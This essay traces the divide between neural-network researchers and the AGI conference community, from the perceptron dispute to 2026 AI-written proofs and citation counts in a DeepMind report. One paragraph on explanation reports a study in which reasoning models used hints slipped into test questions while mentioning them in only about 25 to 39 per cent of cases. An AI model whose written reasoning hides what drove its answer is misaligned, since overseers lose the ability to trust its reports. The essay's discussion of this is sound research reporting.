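The network then adds up information from the tokens in those proportions, a process called attention, and repeats this in each layer. "John" starts out as the same list of numbers in both of Fodor and Pylyshyn's sentences, so the network doesn't need two unrelated units for John. It uses the surrounding words and their order to establish who loves whom. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still object that nothing in the design guarantees systematicity, and that is true, but the network largely learns it when trained on enough text.

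Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about memory also has an answer. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023) describes Dale Schuurmans's demonstration that a language model can imitate a universal computer, without any change to its weights, if it has a separate memory it can read from and write to. This meets the demand for expandable memory, but it does so by placing the network inside something like a conventional computer, which Fodor and Pylyshyn might have taken as support for their own view.

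Goertzel had meanwhile restated the objection about structure for the deep learning era. Image classifiers of the time would confidently assign random patterns to familiar categories, and would misclassify images they had previously gotten right after changes too small for a person to notice. Goertzel (2015), in *Are There Deep Reasons Underlying the Pathologies of Today’s Deep Learning Algorithms?*, suggested that both problems came from the way the networks represented images internally. He thought the same limitation would make such networks hard to combine with the other parts of an AGI. He proposed a deep network whose internal states matched a kind of grammar of images, in which a scene breaks down into objects and objects into parts.

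Combining networks with other methods proved easier than Goertzel feared. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, a survey of the field by a researcher at the Australian National University, gives two examples from DeepMind. AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go, used networks to judge positions and a search procedure to explore possible moves. AlphaGeometry combined a network with symbolic reasoning to solve geometry problems. Neither system needed an image grammar. Goertzel's diagnosis of the failings has held up better, since researchers have found them hard to fix.

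By 2023 Goertzel had conceded part of the argument about structure. In 2015 he had written that nobody had achieved abstract reasoning or complex language processing with a purely subsymbolic system, meaning one without explicit symbols. He now accepted that language models handled complex language quite well, but he still thought they could not manage long chains of reasoning, because an error at any step spoils everything after it. If each step is independently correct with probability p, all n steps are correct with probability pⁿ. A system that is 99 per cent accurate at each step completes 100 steps without error about 37 per cent of the time, and 1,000 steps almost never.

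His examples from that year were persuasive. In one competition problem, ChatGPT concluded that the greatest common divisor of some number and 18 was 5, although 5 does not divide 18. On a collection of university-level science problems, no system he knew of scored above 36 per cent, even with extra tools. At the 2023 AGI conference, the logician Selmer Bringsjord showed that GPT-4 could not find an integer n such that, if n is prime, every positive integer is prime. Any integer that isn't prime will do, since a false statement implies everything. By September, GPT-4 with a tool for running code could solve the problem. Goertzel still found it intuitively clear that no variation on transformers would achieve human-level complex reasoning, by which he meant the reasoning needed for PhD research.

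Mathematical results in 2026 went against that forecast. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s (Aaronson, November 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant gives some terms a minus sign. The determinant is quick to compute, and the proofs establish that no comparably short sequence of additions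 and multiplications gives the permanent.

Both results come with versions for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean would reject a long chain of reasoning that contained the plausible nonsense Goertzel expected. His calculation assumes that nobody catches an error before the next step, but a system that checks its work and goes back can be unreliable at each step and still finish with a correct proof. In 2023 Goertzel himself described an early sign of this, a method in which GPT-4 wrote code to verify its own answers, which raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 54 to 84 per cent.

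Goertzel's forecast might still survive on a technicality, because he exempted future systems with radically new architectures and the companies do not publish their full designs. But he counted a language model with added tools as the same kind of system, as long as the language model was in charge, so tool use alone doesn't qualify a system for the exemption. Advocates of combined systems can fairly point out that Lean is symbolic software. However, a formal version of a finished proof is some way from a mind built around logic, and it is not evidence that the network needed logic to find the proof.

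The proofs also count against Goertzel's broader description of language models as "closed-scope" AI. He meant that they can do a huge but fixed range of tasks, those that people had already demonstrated on the internet, and cannot generalise far beyond it. A new construction for a problem that had defeated the specialists is hard to fit into that range. But in mathematics, unlike in many subjects, a computer can check the answers, and a model can practise on as many problems as its developers can supply. Models may not be as successful where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right.

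### Using knowledge and explaining answers

Attention answers part of Wang's objection about selective use of knowledge, because it picks out the relevant parts of the text the model is given. It does not by itself select among the model's weights, but many designers now add this by dividing parts of the network into "experts" and sending each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion for any one token. A model can also look up a document when it needs one. These methods are cruder than the system Wang had in mind, which would decide which beliefs to consult and for how long, but they deal with much of the practical problem.

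Explanation has fared worse. Present-day models give fluent reasons for their answers and often write out pages of reasoning first. But these reasons are also output from the same network, and they may leave out what determined the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints into test questions. When the models used a hint to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention such hints more often. Written proofs are a partial exception, since readers can check them without knowing how the network produced them.

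### Learning after training

Pretraining, the long first stage in which developers train a language model on a vast body of text, mostly avoids catastrophic forgetting by mixing subjects. The model trains on chemistry, French and cookery in the same stretch, much as the two-weight network would if it alternated between tasks A and B. But this only works for material that developers have when they start. To add something later, they have to either train the model on the new material alone and risk overwriting what it has learned, or keep the old material and mix it in again.

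Language models can learn from a few examples in a way that Wang's paper had not considered. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. If the prompt defines an invented word, the model can use it in a sentence straight away. Its weights do not change, so nothing gets overwritten. This is one-shot learning in real time by ordinary standards, but it lasts only as long as the examples remain in the prompt.

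Developers can extend a model's memory by having it keep notes and reread them. Goertzel mentions AutoGPT, an early program that added a simple long-term memory to GPT-4, but he thought such additions fell well short of human episodic memory, in which people recall events by time, place and relation to themselves. Notes also preserve facts better than skills, since even excellent notes on playing the violin don't enable someone to play it.

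AGI conference researchers had wanted more lasting learning. In *Cumulative Learning?* (2019), Thórisson, Bieger, Wang and colleagues described human learning as continuously accepting new information and unifying it with existing knowledge, without catastrophic side-effects. Deep-learning researchers have been working on the same problem. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts, then measured how far its score fell on a standard set of general-knowledge questions. When they adjusted all the model's weights, its score fell by 89 per cent. With LoRA, a popular technique that trains a small set of added weights, it fell by 71 per cent. They then tried a model with a large bank of memory slots, of which any one input uses only a few, and updated only the slots that the new facts used unusually heavily. This model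 learned as much, and its score fell by only 11 per cent.

The result suggests that Wang was right about the cause of forgetting, which is severe when every lesson changes all the weights and much milder when knowledge is stored in more specific places. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (January 2026), by Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, describes another method. They put a demonstration in the prompt, let the model produce its own answers with that help, and then trained the same model to give such answers without the demonstration. It forgot much less than under ordinary training on demonstrations, and it could learn several skills in sequence. So what a model learns from a prompt can be trained into its weights. These experiments are promising, but they covered limited numbers of tasks and are far from a system that learns continuously for years. The leading companies were still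 releasing their models in numbered versions in late 2026.

Bennett's case against scale is a version of the same objection, restated in terms of data and energy. He borrows Wang's idea of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and says that one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus more. By that standard, today's networks do badly because they need a great deal of energy and enormous numbers of examples (he gives GPT-3's training text as 45 terabytes). A system that needs many examples will also cope badly with anything unusual, because there are few examples of it. Bennett accepts that more data and computing power will eventually work, but thinks the argument for scale depends entirely on that "eventually". He expects AGI to be a fusion of several methods, and defines it as an artificial scientist that can plan and carry out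 useful experiments.

Bennett was too pessimistic when he wrote that models such as GPT-4 would always struggle with novelty. Within a couple of years, their successors were solving open problems in mathematics and doing well on ARC-AGI, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. His diagnosis of the bottleneck looks more accurate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that recent gains in what models can do had come more from better algorithms than from extra computing power. Efficiency did matter, then, but most of the improvement came within deep learning. Bennett's preferred principle is to choose the hypothesis that constrains behaviour least while still meeting the requirements. In experiments, this improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent over choosing the simplest hypothesis, but those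 experiments were on binary arithmetic.

### Is intelligence a function?

A decade after his first paper, Wang returned to what was probably his deepest objection. *Different Conceptions of Learning* (Wang and Li, 2016) distinguished two kinds of learning. In algorithmic learning, one algorithm uses sample inputs and outputs to produce another, which then maps new inputs to outputs on the assumption that similar inputs should have similar outputs. This is function approximation, and it is how engineers train neural networks. In inferential learning, the kind that NARS does, a system learns by reasoning from its experience, using methods such as induction and analogy. In a talk at the same conference, *Deep neural networks can't make AGI*, Brandon Rohrer made the related point that deep learning finds patterns, specifically in weighted combinations of inputs.

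Wang and Li said that NARS has no separate phases for learning and working, and that its responses never settle into a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs. They claimed that its learning is therefore incremental, lifelong and naturally one-shot, but admitted that it is also less predictable. The abstract of *Different Conceptions of Learning* concludes only that inferential learning is "arguably more fundamental" for AGI.

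Part of this objection is hard to sustain. If the input includes everything a system has ever experienced, then NARS computes a function too, as does any program that follows definite rules, so being a function can't disqualify a network. A stronger objection is that the function stays fixed once training ends. A language model's weights do stay fixed while people use it, but its input includes the whole conversation so far and, when it works as an agent, notes, files and the results of its own actions. The same question can therefore get a different answer later. Developers have obtained much of what Wang and Li wanted from a changing system by giving a fixed function a very long input, though permanent learning has been harder to achieve.

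### What AI researchers thought in 2025

By then such doubts were common well outside the AGI conferences. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, argued that current neural networks were a poor basis for AGI. The following year the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a study of where the field was going. A panel of 24 experienced researchers, led by the association's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, covered 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025 (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025).

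The panel also surveyed the wider AI community and heard from 475 people. According to AAAI (2025), 67 per cent gave a university as their main affiliation, 19 per cent worked in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. Landymore reports in *Tip the Scales* that 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. Van der Weij noted on the forum LessWrong that 77 per cent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

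The figure shows that most of the AI researchers who answered were sceptical about the main method. Most respondents had probably never been to an AGI conference. But they were volunteers, and academics heavily outnumbered people from companies, where most of the largest models were being built. They also answered before the biggest advances in mathematical reasoning. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems, the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 per cent on a revised version.

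That doesn't show that the 76 per cent were wrong. If Kaplan is right about the importance of algorithms, what followed did not test scale alone, and people still disagree about whether any existing system is an AGI. But respondents who thought that deep learning itself was about to stall misjudged it badly. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists long-term planning, causal reasoning, continual learning and episodic memory among the weaknesses the panel identified. Models have since become much better at long pieces of work, but continual learning, which Wang was already asking for in 2006, is still mostly confined to laboratory experiments.

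## Why did two groups outside the mainstream not join forces?

In 2007, neural-network researchers and AGI researchers were both unfashionable, and each group included people who wanted to build machines with human-level intelligence. Both also complained that most AI research produced separate solutions to separate problems. Yet each group built its own institutions, perhaps partly because they were marginal in different ways. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had university posts and research grants, but colleagues disliked their method. Many AGI researchers had no academic post, and their colleagues doubted their goal.

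### The perceptron dispute

The neural-network researchers' uneasy relations with the rest of AI went back to the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, developed in the late 1950s with money from the US Navy. His hardware version had 400 light sensors and learned to recognise images by using electric motors to adjust the strengths of its connections. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Rosenblatt told the *New York Times* in 1958 that the perceptron would be the first device to think as the human brain does. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that a perceptron with one layer of adjustable weights could not learn some very simple distinctions.

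The best-known example is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a unit switches on when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold θ, and each input is 0 or 1. The unit has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so θ can't be negative. It has to switch on when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. Since θ isn't negative, w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, so any weights that meet these conditions wrongly switch the unit on when both inputs are 1.

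A network with a second layer can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One middle unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. But researchers had no widely known way to train the middle units until backpropagation became popular in 1986. Minsky and Papert had judged, without proof, that extending the perceptron to more layers would be sterile.

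Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examined the origins of the standard history, in which *Perceptrons* showed that neural networks were a dead end and the field sensibly moved on. Researchers could take the book's proofs as a reason to abandon networks or to look for a way to train more layers. Olazaran argues that the first reading prevailed because symbolic AI was becoming an institution, with its own authorities and system for distributing money, and that reading helped to justify it. When neural networks revived in the 1980s, people rewrote the history. Papert also distrusted the standard history. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the site Daily Papert, he admits that he is not a neutral observer and compares that history to a fairy tale about two sisters, one natural and one artificial, born to the science of cybernetics.

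Money mattered. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) cites an estimate that a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75 per cent of what the US Air Force and the defence research agency ARPA spent on AI between 1964 and 1974. By the 1980s, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM, AI textbooks had stopped discussing neural networks. Most computer science departments had no place for neural-network research, so much of it continued in psychology, physics and electrical engineering. In 1987 neural-network researchers got their own conference, NIPS, now called NeurIPS.

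This history gave neural-network researchers good reason to be wary of the AI establishment. The AGI community was hardly part of that establishment, and its founders had also rejected hand-coded symbolic AI, but outsiders could easily miss the difference. Cardon and two colleagues, all careful historians of the field, missed it in a 2018 footnote that lists "AGI" as another name for symbolic AI, alongside "strong AI" and "good old-fashioned AI". A busy neural-network researcher could have made the same mistake in 2008.

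### What citations show about the split

Cardon and colleagues also measured the division between symbolic and connectionist AI. In February 2018 they collected 27,656 publications that mentioned "artificial intelligence" from Web of Science, a database of academic papers. They took the 100 authors these publications cited most and linked any two who were regularly cited in the same papers. A clustering algorithm then divided the network into two. One cluster had Rumelhart, Hinton and LeCun at its centre, and the other had McCarthy, Minsky, Simon and Newell.

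The map's clusters show whose work other people discussed together, so they are good evidence of two separate conversations but poor evidence that the people in each cluster agreed. The symbolic cluster includes the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, two of symbolic AI's fiercest critics. The connectionist cluster includes Vladimir Vapnik, whose support vector machines were the main rival to neural networks in the 2000s.

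For a second analysis, the team used lists of technical terms to collect 65,522 symbolic and 106,278 connectionist publications, and compared each tradition's influence over time. Connectionism led in the early days of cybernetics, symbolic AI led from the 1960s, and connectionism was clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s. This last finding is odd, because the same article describes 1995 to 2007 as the years when neural-network researchers struggled to get support or publish their papers.

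Neural network researchers were by then arguing mainly with other machine-learning researchers, which partly explains why they had less reason to care about work on designing whole minds. The blog post *Trends in Machine Learning according to Google Scholar* (2005) measured publications containing "neural network" as a proportion of those containing "machine learning". The proportion peaked in 1992 and then fell, while support vector machines kept rising. So neural networks could overtake symbolic AI and still lose ground within machine learning, the field where their advocates now worked.

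### Winning respect with results

The argument within machine learning was largely about convexity. If a model's error is a convex function of its weights, it is shaped like a single bowl, and training that keeps going downhill will reach the bottom. Support vector machines have this property. The error of a neural network with several layers has many dips, so training may stop in one that is not the lowest. Reviewers objected to neural networks for this reason, and mathematicians in the field regarded the networks as a shortcut.

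Few people kept working on neural networks, and they knew each other well. A French computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that when LeCun visited the lab, nobody wanted to eat with him. In recollections gathered by Deep Dojo, Bengio says he had to pressure his students to work on neural networks because they were afraid that conferences would reject their papers, which happened quite often.

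Their most important support came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which had made Hinton a fellow in 1987. Sandusky (2024), in *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, gives the institute's account. In 2004 Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded it to start a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years. LeCun and Andrew Ng were early members. The proposal was to find out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and then to build machines "capable of learning in ways similar to humans". In 2005 the programme held its first summer school, a week in Toronto for 28 competitively selected participants.

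That was a smaller gathering than the Bethesda workshop, but the Toronto school trained young researchers in a common set of methods, which the Bethesda participants lacked. Cardon and colleagues exaggerate when they call CIFAR the group's exclusive source of support. In a 2007 chapter, Bengio and LeCun thank CIFAR's programme for making their discussions with Hinton possible, but they also list grants from the US National Science Foundation and Canadian funding bodies.

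When NIPS turned the group down in 2007, they organised their own meeting on deep learning at a Vancouver hotel and arranged transport from the main conference. LeCun gave a talk asking who was afraid of non-convex functions. He argued that if networks worked better in practice than the theory could guarantee, the theory was unsuitable. His slides (LeCun 2007) report that a support vector machine misclassified 1.4 per cent of the images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, while his best network on the unaltered images misclassified 0.6 per cent.

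LeCun and his colleagues had a harder test than recognizing handwritten digits, which is easy. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) reported results on photographs of 50 toys in five categories, such as trucks and four-legged animals. Each system trained on half the toys and then had to classify the other half, in varying positions and lighting and against cluttered backgrounds.

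| System | Error on cluttered toy images | Training time (minutes on a 1 GHz processor) |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 43.3% | 10,944 |
| Convolutional network after one pass through the data | 16.4% | 420 |
| Same network after 14 passes | 7.2% | 5,880 |
| Trained network with a support vector machine as its last layer | 5.9% | At least 330 more |

The comparison put the support vector machine at some disadvantage because it received raw pixels, whereas people who used the method for vision usually designed features by hand first. The convolutional network already had some knowledge of images built into its connections. Bengio and LeCun acknowledged this and said the support vector machine's poor result was not unexpected. They wanted to know which method needed the least human effort for each new task, and the test was a reasonable way to find out. The researchers they most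 needed to convince already used error rates to settle arguments, so a table like this was hard for them to ignore.

### The ambition behind the benchmarks

Bengio and LeCun coined the term "AI-set" for the tasks an intelligent agent should be able to learn, including vision, hearing, planning and control. Their stated aim was to find learning methods that could handle as much of this set as possible. They called their own attitude optimism and criticised two other common attitudes: defeatism, which was to design a separate solution by hand for every task, and denial, which was to assume that existing general-purpose methods would be enough.

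"Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI", a 2007 paper by Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, objects to what it calls defeatism, which means designing a separate system by hand for each task. It asks how anyone would ever join all the specialised modules into a coherent system, and suggests that doing so would require a new kind of learning even if all the modules existed. Wang and Goertzel had the same worry about narrow AI.

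However, Bengio and LeCun also wrote that the search for a completely general learning method was "doomed to failure". They relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that if every conceivable pattern in the data is equally likely, a method that does well on some problems must do badly on others. A learner therefore needs some assumptions about the world it will face. They hoped that fairly simple assumptions would cover the AI-set, because a brain only has to learn about the world it lives in. Their position was less hostile to AGI than it sounds, because the AGI community's more careful members did not claim that a machine could succeed at every problem either.

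To illustrate a broad assumption, Bengio and LeCun's chapter imagines a learner that prefers the function with the shortest program in the C programming language. They immediately add that they don't recommend building learning algorithms this way. Hutter's AIXI also favours short programs, but they cite neither Hutter nor Solomonoff.

Others shared their ambition. At the 2007 CIFAR summer school, Bengio (2007) asked in his tutorial whether statistical learning was leading to AI, and told students that no algorithm could yet discover high-level abstractions. In 2005, Ng had helped organise a NIPS workshop called "Towards Human-Level AI". The organisers asked whether techniques from the previous decade, such as Bayesian networks and reinforcement learning, could be combined to make progress towards human-level AI, or at least towards "dog-level" or "mouse-level" AI. They also planned to discuss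 what role, if any, remained for more traditional methods, such as logical AI and connectionist architectures.

The invited speakers were LeCun, machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich, computer-vision researcher Jitendra Malik, reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. One attendee took away the message that researchers should perhaps achieve rat-level AI first.

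In his slides *Towards Human-Level AI*, which are undated but probably come from this workshop, LeCun argued for working toward rat-level intelligence. He said that perception and movement take up most of an animal's brain, while tasks once considered intelligent, such as chess and integrals, had turned out to be computationally simple. Robots still couldn't move around by sight without bumping into things. He thought most NIPS papers brought rat-level intelligence no closer and some were a step backward. He warned against building ever taller ladders to reach the Moon, and recommended working on vision and robotics.

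### How the AGI conference found its people

Goertzel and his friends were going to mainstream meetings at about the same time, and were unimpressed. After an AAAI symposium in October 2004, one of them, Bill Hibbard, complained that most of the systems there were built on logical reasoning, with learning added as an afterthought, a complaint LeCun would have shared. In *Ben vs. the AI academics*, Goertzel (2004) replied that the one speaker Hibbard had liked was also moving away from learning. Goertzel sympathised with the speaker, because his own company had recently written a language module by hand for a commercial project. He wrote that the need for regular useful results stops researchers going too far in a useless direction but can greatly slow their progress towards a distant goal.

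Goertzel told Muehlhauser that when planning the conferences he looked beyond his own small network and wrote individually to researchers he thought would be sympathetic, including some he knew only from their work. He invited keynote speakers who did relevant research but would not have submitted a paper. The organisers searched other conferences' websites for people to add to their mailing list, and arranged with AAAI to advertise in its magazine and send postcards to its members. These were sensible ways to find participants, but AAAI was a poor place to look for neural-network researchers, most of whom preferred other venues.

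Goertzel says he insisted on "utter neutrality" about methods. The programme of the first conference, preserved on AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Conference* page, supports this and shows that the organisers did not exclude connectionists. It lists a talk on how probabilistic reasoning might emerge from the brain and another on vector symbolic architectures, which represent symbols as long lists of numbers. The closing panel included John Laird of Soar, Stan Franklin of LIDA, Pei Wang and Włodzisław Duch, a Polish specialist in neural networks.

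The conference particularly suited people who had nowhere else to present their work. A design for a whole mind was too broad for a conference on vision or planning, and its author often had no single result to report. The conference also suited people outside universities. About half of the respondents to the 2009 survey worked outside academia, and that year's tutorials included one by Stephen Reed, a former Cyc researcher who now led his own project, Texai. The sponsors listed on AGI Conference's *Conference Schedule* included Goertzel's company, a private individual, and a laboratory at the University of Tennessee. If each paid the advertised price for its category, they contributed 16,000 dollars in total.

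A neural-network researcher at such a conference would have heard discussion of the long-term goal but found little help with the immediate problem of getting neural networks accepted. The conference's neutrality made it welcoming, but also made it harder for participants to agree on a test that everyone had to pass.

### Separate conferences

The simplest explanation is that researchers went where their colleagues already were. According to Communications of the ACM, two general conferences dominated AI in the 1980s, but by the early 2010s researchers were spread across about a dozen conferences on subjects such as robots, vision and neural networks. Neural-network researchers already had NIPS and the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks, so they did not need another conference. Even when NIPS rejected them in 2007, they hired a room near the NIPS audience.

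People who wanted to discuss human-level AI were just as scattered. A 2006 symposium for AAAI fellows included a session on whether anyone could design an architecture for human-level intelligence, with Russell among the speakers. The grant database Grantome records an award for about 35 leading researchers to spend two days in July 2007 drawing up a research agenda for human-level AI. Their aims for AI included lifelong learning and transferring skills between tasks, which were also subjects at the AGI conferences.

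| Date | Meeting on human-level AI | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2004 | Private symposium in the US Virgin Islands | Minsky and his associates |
| October 2004 | AAAI symposium | Mainstream AI researchers, with Goertzel, Wang and Hibbard |
| December 2005 | NIPS workshop at Whistler | Machine-learning researchers, including LeCun and Ng |
| May 2006 | Workshop in Bethesda | Mostly people Goertzel knew |
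| 2006 | AAAI fellows' symposium | Established AI researchers |
| July 2007 | Workshop near Boston | About 35 invited AI experts |
| March 2008 | First AGI conference, in Memphis | Anyone with a relevant paper |

Seven meetings in just over four years suggest that interest in the goal was fairly widespread, and that people mostly discussed it with colleagues they already had. That habit is the best-supported explanation for why the two groups didn't join forces, because it doesn't require either to have singled out the other. Neural-network researchers also kept away from general AI conferences. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European one, invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested. If they were turning down a large, respectable conference, their absence from a small one needs no special explanation.

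Convenience can't fully explain why the two groups stayed apart, because people travel to unfamiliar conferences when they expect to learn something important. It also explains the neural-network researchers' behavior better than the AGI researchers', since Goertzel was looking for participants and NIPS workshops were not hard to find.

### Two ways to protect a reputation

Each group had a reputation problem, and solving one group's problem could have made the other's worse. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that many AI researchers of the time were privately interested in AGI but ashamed to admit it to their peers. A conference with AGI in its name let them discuss the goal openly with people who shared it. He also co-wrote an article for AAAI's magazine with colleagues from IBM and older academic traditions, to make the goal look more respectable.

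Critics doubted the neural-network researchers' method, and the researchers responded by beating other methods on tests those critics accepted. A public alliance with people whom many academics thought unrealistic would not have improved their results, and it might have given reviewers another reason to reject their work. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Bengio's students feared rejection for working on neural networks, not for wanting human-level AI. Andrew Ng, recalling the Whistler workshop about 17 years later in *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?*, says that AGI was already controversial then and that hype made many respectable scientists avoid the subject. However, he dates the worst of the hype to around 2012, after the two groups had already separated.

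The neural-network researchers were also open about their ambition. Bengio and LeCun put "towards AI" in the title of their chapter, and LeCun accepted an invitation to a workshop with "human-level AI" in its name. But they seem to have avoided asking colleagues to accept the ambition without a result to support it. That reluctance reflects a different standard of evidence from the AGI community's at least as much as a fear of embarrassment.

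### Whole minds or one ability at a time

The groups also disagreed about where to start. LeCun wanted to solve vision first, with a method that might later apply to other things. In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson defend the opposite view. They note that researchers had begun to study online learning, one-shot learning, lifelong learning and skill transfer separately. They think these belong together in a single system, and that studying them separately makes AGI harder to achieve.

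Both sides put this disagreement in writing, although the paper by Wang and colleagues dates from the mid-2010s. Both wanted generality, but Bengio and LeCun wanted it in the learning method, and were content to demonstrate the method on one task at a time, while Wang and his colleagues wanted it in the finished system. A large drop in errors on photographs of toys was therefore progress towards AI by LeCun's standard, because nobody had designed the features by hand, but another special-purpose tool by Wang's.

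The disagreement gave each group a reason to think it could do without the other's results, but it was not enough to keep people from attending the same conferences. Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent and Wang's program for reasoning with too little time and knowledge are very different approaches to intelligence, yet both men came to the AGI conferences. Schmidhuber took part while his group was entering the same kinds of image-recognition contests as LeCun's. If more neural-network researchers had had a practical reason to attend, their views on vision would probably not have stopped them.

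## How little do the two sides read and cite each other today?

Separate conferences don't prove that the two groups ignored each other's work, because people can read papers from conferences they don't attend. Better evidence would be what deep-learning researchers know about AGI and whose papers they cite when they write about it. There is some evidence of both kinds, but less than one would expect from how confidently the usual story is told.

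### A survey in the conference hall

In late 2024 the AI researcher Leo Gao told friends that half the people at NeurIPS, the largest gathering of AI researchers, wouldn't know what AGI was. Gao then stopped people in the conference hall and asked whether they knew what the letters stood for and, if they said yes, what the words were. In *My hobby* (2026), Gao reports that 24 of the 38 people who answered, or 63 per cent, got it right. Some who got it right were puzzled by such a basic question. Most of the others said they didn't know, though a few guessed "artificial generative intelligence" and one suggested "Amazon general intelligence".

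Gao left out two people who said yes but walked away when asked for the words, along with several who refused to answer. Leaving out the two hardly matters, since counting both as right would give 65 per cent and counting both as wrong would give 60. The size of the sample matters more. Even if the 38 had been a random selection of everyone at the conference, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. They weren't quite random, because Gao noticed that people responded much more enthusiastically to some of the companions who came along than to others.

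Readers online raised several objections to the result. One suspected that people who considered AGI to be hype had pretended not to know. Gao replied that those who said no had seemed confused, not dismissive, and that the question was only what the letters stood for. Another asked whether some people knew AGI by a name in their own language. Gao had not recorded anyone's native language but doubted this, because nearly all machine-learning papers are in English. A third found the result implausible because OpenAI and DeepMind had presented many papers at NeurIPS over the years while talking openly about AGI. One person admitted they would probably have said no just to hear the explanation.

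These objections don't seem strong enough to explain away 14 wrong answers out of 38. But some of the people who gave those answers may not have been researchers, since Gao stopped whoever was walking past.

Gao repeated the survey at NeurIPS 2025 with 115 people, and The Atlantic reported that more than a quarter of them could not say what AGI stood for. The figure was 37 per cent the year before, but samples this small could easily differ by that much through chance.

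The Atlantic also reported that only two of the 5,630 papers at the 2025 conference named AGI in their titles. The Logic, a Canadian news site, reported 5,858 accepted papers, perhaps because it included a category that The Atlantic left out, but the proportion is tiny on either count.

### Why acronyms and titles are poor measures

Someone can learn what AGI stands for from a newspaper article about OpenAI and never hear of NARS, OpenCog or the AGI conference, so the 63 per cent is almost certainly far above the share of people at NeurIPS who knew anything about the conference's work. The question could also miss someone who knows relevant work, such as a specialist in reinforcement learning theory who knows Hutter's AIXI well but never uses the acronym. It suited Gao's purpose, which was to find out how much of a bubble people in the San Francisco Bay Area live in. To measure neglect of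 a literature, an interviewer would have to ask people to name a paper from an AGI conference, or at least someone who speaks there.

Titles also mislead because papers cited in work on AGI often don't mention it in their own titles. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop after it reaches human level, has 226 references, but only five name AGI in their titles. Searching the titles for AGI would miss all eight NeurIPS papers the report cites, including the one on AlexNet, and all four papers from the AGI conference's own proceedings.

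### Who gets cited in *From AGI to ASI*

The same reference list provides a more direct test of neglect. The report's 14 authors include Marcus Hutter; Shane Legg, who suggested the community's name; and Laurent Orseau, who co-wrote a paper for the 2011 AGI conference. The report should therefore be more likely than any other from a leading deep-learning company to cite the AGI community.

In the table below, a reference counts as a conference paper if it appeared in the annual proceedings, which dblp lists by volume. A reference counts for each of its authors, so it can appear in more than one row. The last column gives the number of references that share an author with the DeepMind report.

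| Type of reference | Number out of 226 | Sharing an author with the report |
|---|---|---|
| AGI conference proceedings, 2008 onwards | 4 | 1 |
| Volume from the 2006 Bethesda workshop | 1 | 1 |
| *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* | 0 | 0 |
| Work by Ben Goertzel | 1 | 0 |
| Work by Pei Wang | 0 | 0 |
| Work by Kristinn Thórisson | 0 | 0 |
| Work by Shane Legg | 6 | 6 |
| Work by Marcus Hutter | 14 | 14 |

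Three of the references are by Legg and Hutter together, so the two men account for 17 between them. In all, 22 references fit at least one row, about 10 per cent of the list. Of these, 18 are self-citations, sharing an author with the report. The other four make up just under 2 per cent of the list.

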